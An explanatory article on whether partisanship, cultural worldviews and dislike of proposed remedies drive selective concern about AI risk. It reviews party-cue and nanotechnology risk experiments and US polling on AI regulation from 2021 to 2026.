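# Political ideology and selective concern about AI risk

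## What selective concern is and how it can be shown

In 2024, Republicans and Democrats in the United States had roughly the same opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. By May 2026, Democrats had almost no favourable view of those companies left, while Republicans had come to like them more, The Washington Times (2026) reported from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations. In between, a new administration that favoured fast AI development took office and reversed earlier federal oversight. Both groups of voters had seen the same new products, so the products alone cannot explain the split. Politics may not explain all of it either, since people with different jobs and values can react differently to the same news.

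Selective concern means worrying about a technology's risk, or wanting the government to regulate it, when one firm or cause is involved but not when another is, even though the risk is similar. For example, a voter might want a federal investigation of one company's driverless cars but not of a rival's, even though the two fleets crash equally often. The main difficulty is showing that the risks are similar, because "AI risk" covers chatbots that slant their answers on politics, cars that hit pedestrians, software that helps a thief break into a bank, and the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Someone who worries about one of these but not another may have considered both and reached different conclusions.

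### Whose concern

Voters, elected politicians, advocacy groups and commentators all take part in these disputes, and each leaves different evidence. Voters answer surveys, often about matters they have hardly considered, and pollsters can randomly vary the questions. Politicians leave bills, votes and public letters, and voters take cues from them. Advocacy groups publish positions over many years, but a group founded to fight one danger is not being inconsistent when it ignores others. Commentators choose their own subjects, and a critic looking for two columns that conflict can usually find them.

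A charge of selective concern against "the left" or "the right" can easily combine statements by different people. A party's average opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, if people who like a firm's owner join the party and people who dislike the owner leave it.

Politicians and voters may divide over AI in different ways and at different times. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of US state legislators with case studies of state AI laws, found evidence of broad early support for AI regulation in both parties, even for the kinds that seemed more likely to be contentious. Local officials seemed more divided. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, analysed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Republicans were less favourable than Democrats to government regulation of AI in general and to specific measures such as bias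 audits for hiring software and rules on AI in parole and sentencing. Both findings can be true, because most members of each party can support a law even if one party supports it more strongly.

### Following the party

The simplest possible cause is the party cue, a signal such as a politician's endorsement that shows people which side their party is on. Few voters will read a bill on AI audits, and following a trusted politician takes less effort.

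In the classic experiment, reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students for what he told them was a study of memory for current events. Each student read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. No existing programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Cohen also varied the plan's backers, so that either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported it, or the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

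Liberals gave the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no significant effect on the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings. Liberals rated the harsh plan backed by Democrats higher (5.70) than the generous plan backed by Republicans (3.75).

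Cohen's follow-up studies are evidence against the idea that the students skimmed the article and went by the label. Liberals who saw no party label preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. With labels attached, liberals preferred the harsh Democratic plan to the generous Republican one, 5.00 to 3.20. Labels also reversed the preferences of conservatives who read both plans side by side. Those who saw the labels said they had read as closely as those who did not, and they recalled about as many details. Students who knew more about welfare did not follow their party any less.

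Cohen asked the students in the first study what had shaped their view. They rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at only 3.25. A voter's sincere explanation of why one firm worries them and another does not is therefore weak evidence for or against selective concern.

These were small groups of committed partisans reading about nearly unanimous parties. Cohen expected the effect to be strongest where a proposal's merits are ambiguous and to fade on matters such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake. Later studies with larger samples found that content matters more. In *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (2024), Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem described an invented Republican candidate for Congress to 1,346 American adults. They randomly varied whether he held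 the usual Republican positions on tax, health care and immigration or the opposite ones, and whether Donald Trump endorsed him, declined to endorse him or went unmentioned. When the candidate held Democratic-sounding positions, Trump's endorsement raised Republicans' stated likelihood of voting for him by 11 points on a 100-point scale and lowered Democrats' by 14. Averaged over both sets of positions, though, Republicans moved 16 points in response to policy and only 5 in response to the endorsement, and the 5-point shift could have been due to chance.

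Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found a similar limit, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). People who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. This suggests that party cues matter most for AI rules that few people understand, and less when the content of a rule is clear.

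### Values, owners and remedies

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit one's values about how society should be organised. Unlike party cues, it does not depend on politicians. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues popularised the term. Researchers place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, which accepts differences of rank and authority, to egalitarianism, which seeks to level them. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves and be left alone to do so, to communitarianism, the view that society owes its members security and may restrict them to provide it. Hierarchical individualists have a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because admitting the danger would give the government a reason to restrain business. Egalitarian communitarians have the opposite motive. Kahan's group tested the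 idea on nanotechnology, a subject most Americans knew little about.

Values of this kind change slowly, so the theory predicts that concern based on them will persist when a firm's owner changes political sides. This prediction helps distinguish the theory from party loyalty. If opinion of the firm reverses within a year or two, values are a poor explanation.

Dislike of the owner better explains sudden turns. People's feelings about a founder or chief executive can affect their beliefs about the founder's products. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, offers indirect evidence. It found that hostility towards the other party had little effect on issues that were already political, but made seemingly neutral ones political. A new technology with a famous owner seems a good candidate to become political in the same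 way. Hostility can also make people willing to give up money. In a randomised POLITICO/Public First experiment, summarised in Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, Trump's opponents were willing to give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist a policy he supported. The median Trump supporter would pay about $65 a month more in tax for a bill he endorsed.

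Solution aversion is doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay tested it in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In the best-known experiment, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a climate policy that stressed regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated one that stressed the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who saw the market policy. Democrats' beliefs did not vary with the policy.

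Campbell and Kay then looked for the effect among liberals, using the issue of violent home break-ins. When the proposed solution involved looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This matters for AI because it suggests that the mechanism is not limited to one party.

The three experiments had samples of 120 to 188 people, so the gap between 22% and 55% probably comes from a few dozen Republicans in each group, and the researchers asked for larger studies. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four more experiments. The researchers paired issues on which the parties did not differ with liberal or conservative solutions, and found that the parties then differed in their concern. Some people played the problem down when the solution offended them, and others played it up when the solution pleased them,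 which the researchers call solution attraction. Two of the three researchers had also run the original study, so this work extends the finding but does not independently replicate it.

Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, discuss Campbell and Kay's 2014 result alongside work by other teams. In one of these experiments, Hardisty and colleagues found that partisan differences in support for a charge on carbon disappeared when it was called a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax". This shows that people react to the remedy, but not that they revise their beliefs about the climate, which is the more surprising half of Campbell and Kay's claim.

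A person who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic but opposes a federal licensing agency disagrees about policy. They show solution aversion only if the prospect of the agency lowers their estimate of the danger.

### Explanations that need no bias

Suppose a poll finds people eager to regulate firm A and indifferent to firm B. They may have good reasons, most obviously that the firms' harms differ. Lauderdale and Blumenau, in *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, separate three things that voters can disagree about when they rank problems: how bad a problem is for each person it affects, how common it is, and whether government action can help. Two voters can agree that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty face recognition is terrible and still disagree about how often it happens.

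The remedies may differ too. Making a company report its accidents is a mild step, while forcing a foreign owner to sell the company is drastic. A person can consistently support the first for A and oppose the second for B, even if A and B are equally dangerous.

Material interests also affect which AI risks people worry about. A lorry driver has more to fear from driverless lorries than from a chatbot with political opinions, while an investor in a chipmaker may fear the chatbot more. Exposure to harm has a similar effect. In Germany and the United States, women were more likely than men to support interventions in AI systems to improve safety and reduce bias, which *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) links to women's greater exposure to online harassment and misrepresentation.

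People may also distrust whoever would enforce the rule. A Pew Research Center survey, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. A Democrat who wanted an AI regulator in 2023 but hesitates in 2026 may fear AI as much as before but trust the people in office less. Similarly, someone's view of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic may depend mostly on their opinion of the Pentagon.

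This last explanation is difficult to assess because trust in government itself varies by party. Distrust of an administration can be well founded and still follow party lines, so a survey that records only the distrust cannot show whether it is well founded or merely partisan.

### The matched comparison

Researchers can separate these causes by comparing a group's answers when the risk stays the same and only the firm, sponsor or speaker changes. This is called a matched comparison. The cleanest version is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to different wordings so that differences in their answers can be traced to the wording.

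In this example, the firms and figures are invented. Alder and Birch both sell chatbots. Alder's founder gives money to Democrats, and Birch's founder gives to Republicans. A pollster tells each respondent about one of the firms and says that its chatbot gave out instructions for making a poison either 2 or 20 times in 100 safety tests. The firm and the number are both chosen at random. The pollster then asks whether the law should require an outside agency, the same one in every case, to test the firm's next model before release.

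| Invented figures: share wanting the test | Alder, 2 in 100 | Alder, 20 in 100 | Birch, 2 in 100 | Birch, 20 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55% | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| Republicans | 65% | 80% | 45% | 60% |

In the Democrats' row, moving from Alder to Birch at the same failure rate adds 20 points, which is the effect of the name. Moving from 2 failures to 20 at the same firm adds 15 points, which is the effect of the risk. Republicans respond to the risk by the same 15 points, but for them moving from Alder to Birch subtracts 20. Both parties in this made-up country are selective, but they also respond to danger.

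Now suppose the pollster could not run an experiment and could only ask about the real chatbots, and that Alder's fails 20 times in 100 and Birch's twice. Polls would find 70% of Democrats in favour of a test for Alder's chatbot and 75% for Birch's, so Democrats would look almost even-handed despite the 20-point name effect. If the failure rates were reversed, the figures would be 55% and 90%. A critic could then call the 35-point gap a double standard, although the name effect would still be 20 points and the other 15 would be a sensible response to a more dangerous product.

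Two separate polls also tend to differ in ways besides the firm. One may ask about "safety rules" in March and the other about "government control" in October, with a scandal in between and a different polling company for each. Random assignment within a single survey removes those differences, apart from chance, which can still have a large effect. If two polls each include 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, and support is near 50%, sampling error alone could shift the partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer) by almost ten points from one poll to the other. Experiments of that size are just as noisy. Blatte and colleagues had 481 Republicans spread over six versions of their question, about 80 in each, and warned that some of their tests had little power to detect real effects.

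Another problem with polls that ask the same people about a danger and a remedy is that either opinion could influence the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans in both parties who believed more firmly in climate change supported climate policy more. They pointed out that belief could lead people to support the policy or, as in solution aversion, dislike of the policy could lead them to doubt climate change.

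A well-made experiment can show that the name matters without showing why. Some respondents will treat the founder's politics as information. If they think Birch's friends in government will shield it from ordinary inspection, it is reasonable for them to want an outside test of Birch and not of Alder. Researchers can learn more about the reason by also asking what people now believe about the firm. Cohen did this in a fourth study and found that the party label had changed what students thought the welfare plan contained and which moral values they saw in it. An equivalent AI study would tell respondents that the two chatbots fail at equal rates, then immediately ask how often they expect each one to fail. If the answers differed, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything but the name.

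Most of this evidence is American, including the experiments of Cohen, of Campbell and Kay, and of Blatte and colleagues. Evidence from other countries is thinner but points the same way. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two Finnish welfare reforms as a natural experiment and found that voters' views shifted in response to reforms their own party had begun. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* found that Green Party supporters in Germany favored all four forms of AI moderation more than other voters did, as did Democrats in the United States. The German result could equally reflect party cues or people choosing the Greens because they already held such views.

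The cue and solution experiments described here were about welfare, a candidate for Congress, the climate and crime, not AI. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* comes closer. Its researchers planned to run it from August to November 2026, asking people to think about AI through different identities and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with AI's social and economic effects. But it varies how people see themselves and does not include the firm.

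## The nanotechnology experiments

Between December 2006 and April 2008, the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, ran three experiments on how Americans judge the risks of nanotechnology, the science of making and using materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Few people already had a view to defend, since 53% of those in the first survey had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and 28% had heard just a little. Republicans and Democrats judged it almost identically. If groups of Americans came to disagree about it, loyalty to a firm or a politician would be an unlikely reason.

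The researchers expected disagreement anyway, because of cultural cognition. They predicted that hierarchical individualists, who respect rank and self-reliance, would see nanotechnology as a promising industry, while egalitarian communitarians would see it as a danger. The team included Geoffrey Cohen, who ran the welfare experiment on party labels.

### Two paragraphs of information

Polls had found that the few people who knew something about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that others would come to like it as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested that prediction against their own in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. They surveyed 1,862 adults online. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs. One listed benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers,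 new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other listed concerns: the particles might harm people who breathe them in, the materials might damage the environment, and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. Everyone then said whether the benefits would slightly or greatly outweigh the risks, or the reverse.

The paragraphs barely changed opinion overall. Among people who had not read them, 53% thought the benefits were greater than the risks and 36% thought the risks were greater. Among those who had, the figures were 57% and 38%. But people with different worldviews reacted in opposite ways. On a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher score means greater perceived benefits, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.81 if they had read the paragraphs and 2.65 if they had not. Egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.57 if they had read them and 2.73 if they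 had not.

A chart in Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, a later handbook chapter, shows a far more dramatic version of this result. Without information, 61% of each group judge the benefits greater than the risks. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists do, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians. According to Kahan's caption, these percentages come from a statistical simulation. The researchers fitted an equation linking people's answers to their worldview, familiarity with nanotechnology and whether they had read the paragraphs, then calculated what it predicted for each type of person.

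The raw averages follow the same pattern, but the shift is smaller. The two groups start 0.08 points apart and end 0.24 points apart in the other direction, on a scale where a whole point separates "slightly" from "greatly". The change is statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction and is easier to pass than a two-tailed test. The roughly 350 informed people fell into four worldview groups, which averaged fewer than 90 members each.

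Liberals and conservatives also responded differently to the paragraphs. Among people who had read nothing, liberals were more favourable than conservatives by 0.12 points; among those who had read the paragraphs, liberals were less favourable by 0.09. The swing was 0.21 points, compared with 0.32 for the two worldview groups. Between Republicans and Democrats it was only 0.12, too small to be statistically significant. Comparing people by party would therefore have mostly missed the reaction found by comparing worldviews, but comparing liberals with conservatives would have shown much of it.

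The experiment also explains why people misread the polls. Of those who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But they were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, genetically modified food and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology cannot have caused their lower concern about guns. Kahan and colleagues found that people who were both hierarchical and individualistic were the most likely to have learned about nanotechnology. If learning had produced the enthusiasm, reading the two paragraphs should have made newcomers more enthusiastic, but on average it did not. The same caution applies to any poll in which people who know more about a technology fear it less.

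These results don't prove that either group reasoned badly. Participants read that research on the risks was inconclusive, and the survey asked them to weigh the risks against the benefits. Someone who cares little about better sunscreen and a great deal about privacy could believe everything they read and still conclude that the risks are greater. Random assignment shows that the information caused the split, but not whether people disagreed about the facts or about what matters.

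### The same arguments from different experts

The second experiment is closer to a matched comparison, because the arguments stayed the same while the speakers changed. Braman, Kahan and colleagues ran it on about 1,600 adults in the summer of 2007 and reported it in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (2008). They wrote two short arguments. In "Develop now, regulate later", they listed the benefits, accepted that government might study and monitor the industry, and warned that restrictive rules would drive away investment. In "Regulate now, develop later", they conceded that there was no conclusive evidence of harm but called it common sense to investigate before allowing commercial products.

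Half of the first 800 people read both arguments, which were not attributed to anyone, and the other half read neither. Everyone then rated seven statements, which the researchers combined into a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning more concern. Individualists who read the arguments were less worried than those who did not (3.57 against 3.66), while communitarians who read them were more worried than those who did not (3.76 against 3.63).

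The other 800 read the same arguments from invented "policy experts at major universities", each shown with a photograph and a list of books. Other volunteers had confirmed beforehand that people could guess the experts' values from the photographs and book lists. The hierarchical individualist had written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work* and *The War on American Manhood*. The egalitarian communitarian's books included *People Before Profit!* and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The other two experts held the remaining combinations of values. The researchers randomly varied which position each expert argued for.

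| What people saw | Average concern, hierarchs | Average concern, egalitarians |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Both arguments, no experts | 3.64 | 3.70 |
| Egalitarian expert for waiting, hierarchical expert for development | 3.34 | 3.76 |
| Hierarchical expert for waiting, egalitarian expert for development | about 3.67 | about 3.59 |
| Both kinds of expert equally likely on either side | about 3.64 | about 3.64 |

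When the arguments had no speaker attached, hierarchs and egalitarians differed by 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. When the experts took the sides that their values would suggest, the gap grew to 0.42. Nearly all of the increase came from hierarchs, who worried much less once an expert like themselves defended development, while egalitarians' concern hardly changed.

When the experts swapped sides, egalitarians became the less worried group. Braman and colleagues wrote that egalitarians had become "so convinced of nanotechnology's benefits" that they overtook hierarchs, which is a generous description of a difference of about 0.08 points. The reported significance test covers the change in the groups' relative positions between debates, not the reversed gap itself. The swap clearly removed a large divide, but the evidence that it created an opposite one is weak.

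The last row of the table may matter more in practice, since real experts seldom all switch sides. When people were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, they could not tell which position people like them held. The divide between hierarchs and egalitarians disappeared, though people still disagreed about nanotechnology.

The results for individualists and communitarians were similar but less neat. When the egalitarian communitarian argued for waiting and the hierarchical individualist for development, individualists averaged about 3.28 and communitarians about 3.70. When those two experts swapped sides, the gap narrowed to about 3.48 against 3.61 but did not reverse, and mixing them closed it. Other pairings of experts had weaker effects. Each debate also had few participants, because the 800 people were spread over so many.

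The experiment shows that the speaker matters, but it cannot separate the effect of values from that of party cues. An American who reads the title *Why Big Government Doesn't Work* will probably guess how the expert votes. To explain the effect, the researchers suggested that people may assume a like-minded expert knows more than they do, or may take the expert's position as a sign of what others like them believe. The second explanation is close to Cohen's account of party labels, and the researchers cited his welfare experiment for it.

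Following a like-minded expert can also be sensible. The experts were recommending a policy, and the right policy depends partly on how much harm one will accept for how much benefit. People who cannot judge the science have some reason to prefer an adviser who would weigh harm against benefit as they would. This defence covers the choice between waiting and developing. It is a weaker defence of judging an expert's competence by his conclusions, as people did in a later experiment by Kahan and two colleagues. They asked people whether an invented professor with a doctorate from an elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert" on climate change, nuclear power or concealed handguns. People were much more likely to agree when his view matched the one their worldview favoured. In a poll for the same study, both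 hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought that scientific opinion differed from the National Academy's published position whenever that position went against their worldview.

Kahan also repeated the swap with a different risk. About 1,500 Americans considered whether the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted infection that causes cervical cancer, was safe for girls. Matching the experts to their expected sides again widened the divide, and swapping or mixing them narrowed it. This time hierarchical individualists were the ones worried, because hierarchs associated the vaccine with premarital sex and individualists disliked a state programme.

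### Consumer goods, pollution and weapons

The third experiment left out the experts and varied which use of nanotechnology people read about. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports it along with the first two. In April 2008, 1,600 adults each read one of four versions of a made-up newspaper article. All four contained the same balanced summary of benefits and risks, but the headline and the first and last paragraphs emphasised consumer goods, government monitoring of industrial pollution, a commercial market in devices that clean up the environment, or defence against chemical and biological weapons.

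The researchers predicted that the version about consumer goods would please hierarchical individualists, especially white men, and put off egalitarian communitarians. They expected pollution monitoring to do the opposite, since it implies that industry needs watching. Commercial clean-up devices, which they called "green to gold", would please both groups by combining profit with environmental protection. Weapons defence would divide hierarchs, who would welcome a reason to defer to authority, from individualists, who would fear for their liberty.

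| Emphasis of the article | White male hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 2.74 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Pollution monitoring | 3.18 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Commercial clean-up | 2.89 | 3.14 | 3.17 |
| Weapons defence | 2.99 | 3.36 | 3.26 |

A higher score again means more concern, on a six-point scale. The first two predictions roughly held. The divide over consumer goods disappeared when the article was about pollution monitoring, and that change was statistically significant. The remaining gap of 0.17 points, in the opposite direction, was not. The change came only from white male hierarchical individualists, 49% of whom expected large risks with consumer goods and 62% with pollution monitoring. The share of egalitarian communitarians stayed at about 60%. The result also depends on singling out white men, who numbered between 76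 and 99 in each version. Hierarchical individualists of both sexes and all races averaged 3.00 for consumer goods, almost the same as egalitarian communitarians.

The other two predictions failed. "Green to gold" did not reassure both groups, and it worried egalitarian communitarians more than consumer goods did. Hierarchs and individualists did not split over the weapons article, which produced the most concern overall even though it described nanotechnology as a protection. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that vivid dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater and biological attack, made readers anxious, and that the anxiety spread to nanotechnology. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

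The pollution article resembles the experiments on solution aversion. The same group had already run a version with climate change, in which individualists and hierarchs were more willing to accept a report on global warming when it recommended nuclear power than when it recommended stricter pollution controls.

### What the worldview scales measure

The theory adds to what party and ideology explain only if its worldview scales measure something different from them. Some of the statements on the scales sound like ordinary American politics. People count as individualists partly by agreeing that "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money", and as hierarchs partly by agreeing that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. In the second nanotechnology experiment, four of the seven statements in the measure of concern were about restricting or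 delaying the technology. To that extent, the finding that individualists were less "concerned" means only that people who dislike regulation in general also dislike regulating nanotechnology. Kahan treats the statements as outward signs of a deeper disposition. That is a fair reply for the first experiment, which asked only about benefits and risks, but a weaker one for the second.

For the second experiment, Braman and colleagues also ran a statistical analysis that included the two worldview scales alongside party, ideology, sex, race, age, income, education, prior knowledge and general fear of environmental risks. Together these explained 17% of the variation in concern among people who saw no arguments and 27% among those who saw them. Neither worldview scale was a statistically significant predictor in either group. The strongest predictors were environmental fear and prior knowledge.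 Because a person's values probably shape their environmental fear, controlling for that fear may understate the effect of values on concern.

Kahan's best evidence that the worldview scales add explanatory power comes from a separate survey of 1,800 Americans. White men worry less than other people about climate change, air pollution and nuclear power. The difference between white people and others remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and ideology, but disappeared once they added hierarchy and individualism. The low concern was specific to hierarchical white men. Kahan reports that worldviews also explained views on the dangers of guns and abortion better than ideology did.

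Earlier critics had attacked a different set of scales, which the psychologist Karl Dake built in the early 1990s from surveys in San Francisco and Oakland, California. The scales measured hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism separately. Dake did not report their reliability, and Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who tested the theory repeatedly, published estimates showing that it was only moderate. Critics also objected that worldviews explained little of the variation in people's judgements of risk. Because the measures were separate, a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory made no clear prediction for that person. Kahan's replacement puts opposite values at the two ends of a single scale, so each person has one position on it.

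Kahan's scales solved that problem but have not proved clearly better than Dake's. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, gave Americans several versions of both kinds of scale and asked about ten hazards. After controlling for demographics, updated versions of Dake's scales explained more of the variation than Kahan's did, but no measure was consistently better at predicting whether a given worldview would make people more worried or less. Kahan also suspected that his scales would perform poorly abroad if they were simply translated. He thinks researchers should write new statements for each country, because Americans attach particular meanings to phrases such as "welfare cheats". That is reasonable, but it means we can infer little about other countries from the nanotechnology results.

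Another finding from Kahan's group has been hard to replicate. He and three colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers were the most politically biased when interpreting data on gun control, apparently because they used their skill selectively. Persson and colleagues repeated the study with a larger sample and a plan published in advance, and did not find that bias increased with numerical skill. Kahan and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original, had already disputed an earlier failure to replicate it. Because the dispute is about whether skill makes bias worse, it does not refute the simpler claim behind the nanotechnology studies, that values affect how people take in information. But it is a reason for caution about results that only one group has produced.

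Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic have also written about how governments should respond to such findings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted regulators to correct public misjudgements of risk. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied that worldviews affect the judgements of experts as well as the public, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss people's fears as faulty reasoning. They are right that deciding to accept a risk involves values, but whether nanoparticles damage the lungs is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's worldview.

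### From nanotechnology to AI

Unlike nanotechnology in 2006, AI in 2026 is something people have used, read about for years and heard politicians take sides on. They would already have opinions before reading two balanced paragraphs about it. It is unclear whether the same values still predict who worries about AI.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults about six uses of AI and found that individualism and egalitarianism both helped to explain attitudes, as the theory would suggest. A general dislike of risk and a general suspicion of technology also helped to explain them, though neither is a view about how society should be organised. People who expected more benefit from a use of AI were more willing to see it adopted, but expected benefit did not explain their views on governing it.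 Someone can therefore welcome an AI system and still want rules for it, and a poll that measures only enthusiasm will miss this. Because the study was a survey rather than an experiment, it cannot show that the values came before the attitudes.

Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, is harder to fit with the nanotechnology results. In five survey experiments, more conservative people were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less, apparently because they thought it riskier. Information about nanotechnology, by contrast, had made conservatives slightly more favourable to it and liberals less favourable. AI is a commercial technology that might invite government regulation, so hierarchical individualists would be expected to defend it.

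The theory can explain this result if conservatives see AI as a threat to established roles and ways of living and not mainly as an industry. Hierarchical individualists were also the worried side in the vaccine experiment. But the theory could explain either outcome afterwards, so it predicted neither. Researchers can't predict who will fear a technology until they know what it means to people, and the clean-up and weapons articles show that even the Yale group guessed wrong about that.

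Later polls weaken the idea that conservatives are by nature more averse to AI. Pew Research Center surveys found Republicans more worried than Democrats in the early 2020s, but the parties were equally worried by 2025. In the 2026 corporate reputation poll, Republicans viewed AI companies more favourably than Democrats did. Some of the shift may come from the questions, since being comfortable with a machine doing a task is not the same as liking the firm that built it, and a person can be conservative without being a Republican. Even so, worldviews do not change within a few years, so the link that Castelo and Ward found probably depended on what AI meant to conservatives in 2021, before people associated it with particular companies and a particular government.

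## Opinion on AI regulation when no firm is named

A poll about Tesla or Anthropic measures opinions of both the firm and AI. Separating the two requires a baseline, which is the gap between the parties when a question mentions no company, politician or bill. That gap has shifted since 2021, and by late 2026 it had changed direction.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar, and has changed little since. In June 2026 it was again 52% (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

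The total stayed flat, but concern changed in both parties. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the figures by party, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the shares were 50% and 51%. The Democratic share had risen 20 points from 31% in 2021, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president, so a reaction to Donald Trump's return cannot account for most of the rise. The nine-point Republican fall came later, over a period that includes the 2024 election.

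By late 2026, the parties were no longer equally concerned. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. In October, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. These results are not directly comparable with Pew's, since someone can think the risks very serious and still be more excited than concerned. But Democrats were more worried than Republicans by over ten points in both polls, whereas Republicans were more concerned by 13 points in Pew's 2023 survey.

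Studies of opinion about a single firm have to account for changes in opinion about AI in general. A 20-point rise in Democrats' worry about one company's AI between 2021 and 2025 would only match the rise in their worry about AI in general, so the company's name would have had no additional effect.

### Confidence in the regulator

Trust in the government changed faster than worry did. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, repeated two questions from 2024.

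| Share with little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Among all adults, distrust of companies was 59% in both years, so the total again gives no hint that the parties had separated.

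The presidency changed hands in January 2025, between the two surveys, and with it control of the agencies that would write and enforce any federal rule. The reversal was visible by March 2025, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Anderson and Bishop report. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, so Democrats had evidently not given up on regulation itself. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

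Democrats may have had good reasons. The EU had passed a broad AI law, while the new administration had reversed earlier federal oversight, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules could rate the two regulators on their records. The Republican change is harder to explain that way, because Republican doubts fell by nine points between 2024 and 2026 although the federal government did not obviously become better at regulating AI. Some Republicans may have been judging the record too, if they count leaving companies alone as effective regulation, but the others were probably judging the president.

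### How the question changes the gap

In 2026 polls, majorities of both parties favoured regulating AI, but the partisan gap ranged from almost nothing to 24 points, depending on the question.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% answered "too little" and 8% "too much". The polling company SSRS conducted the survey between 17 February and 20 March, mostly online.

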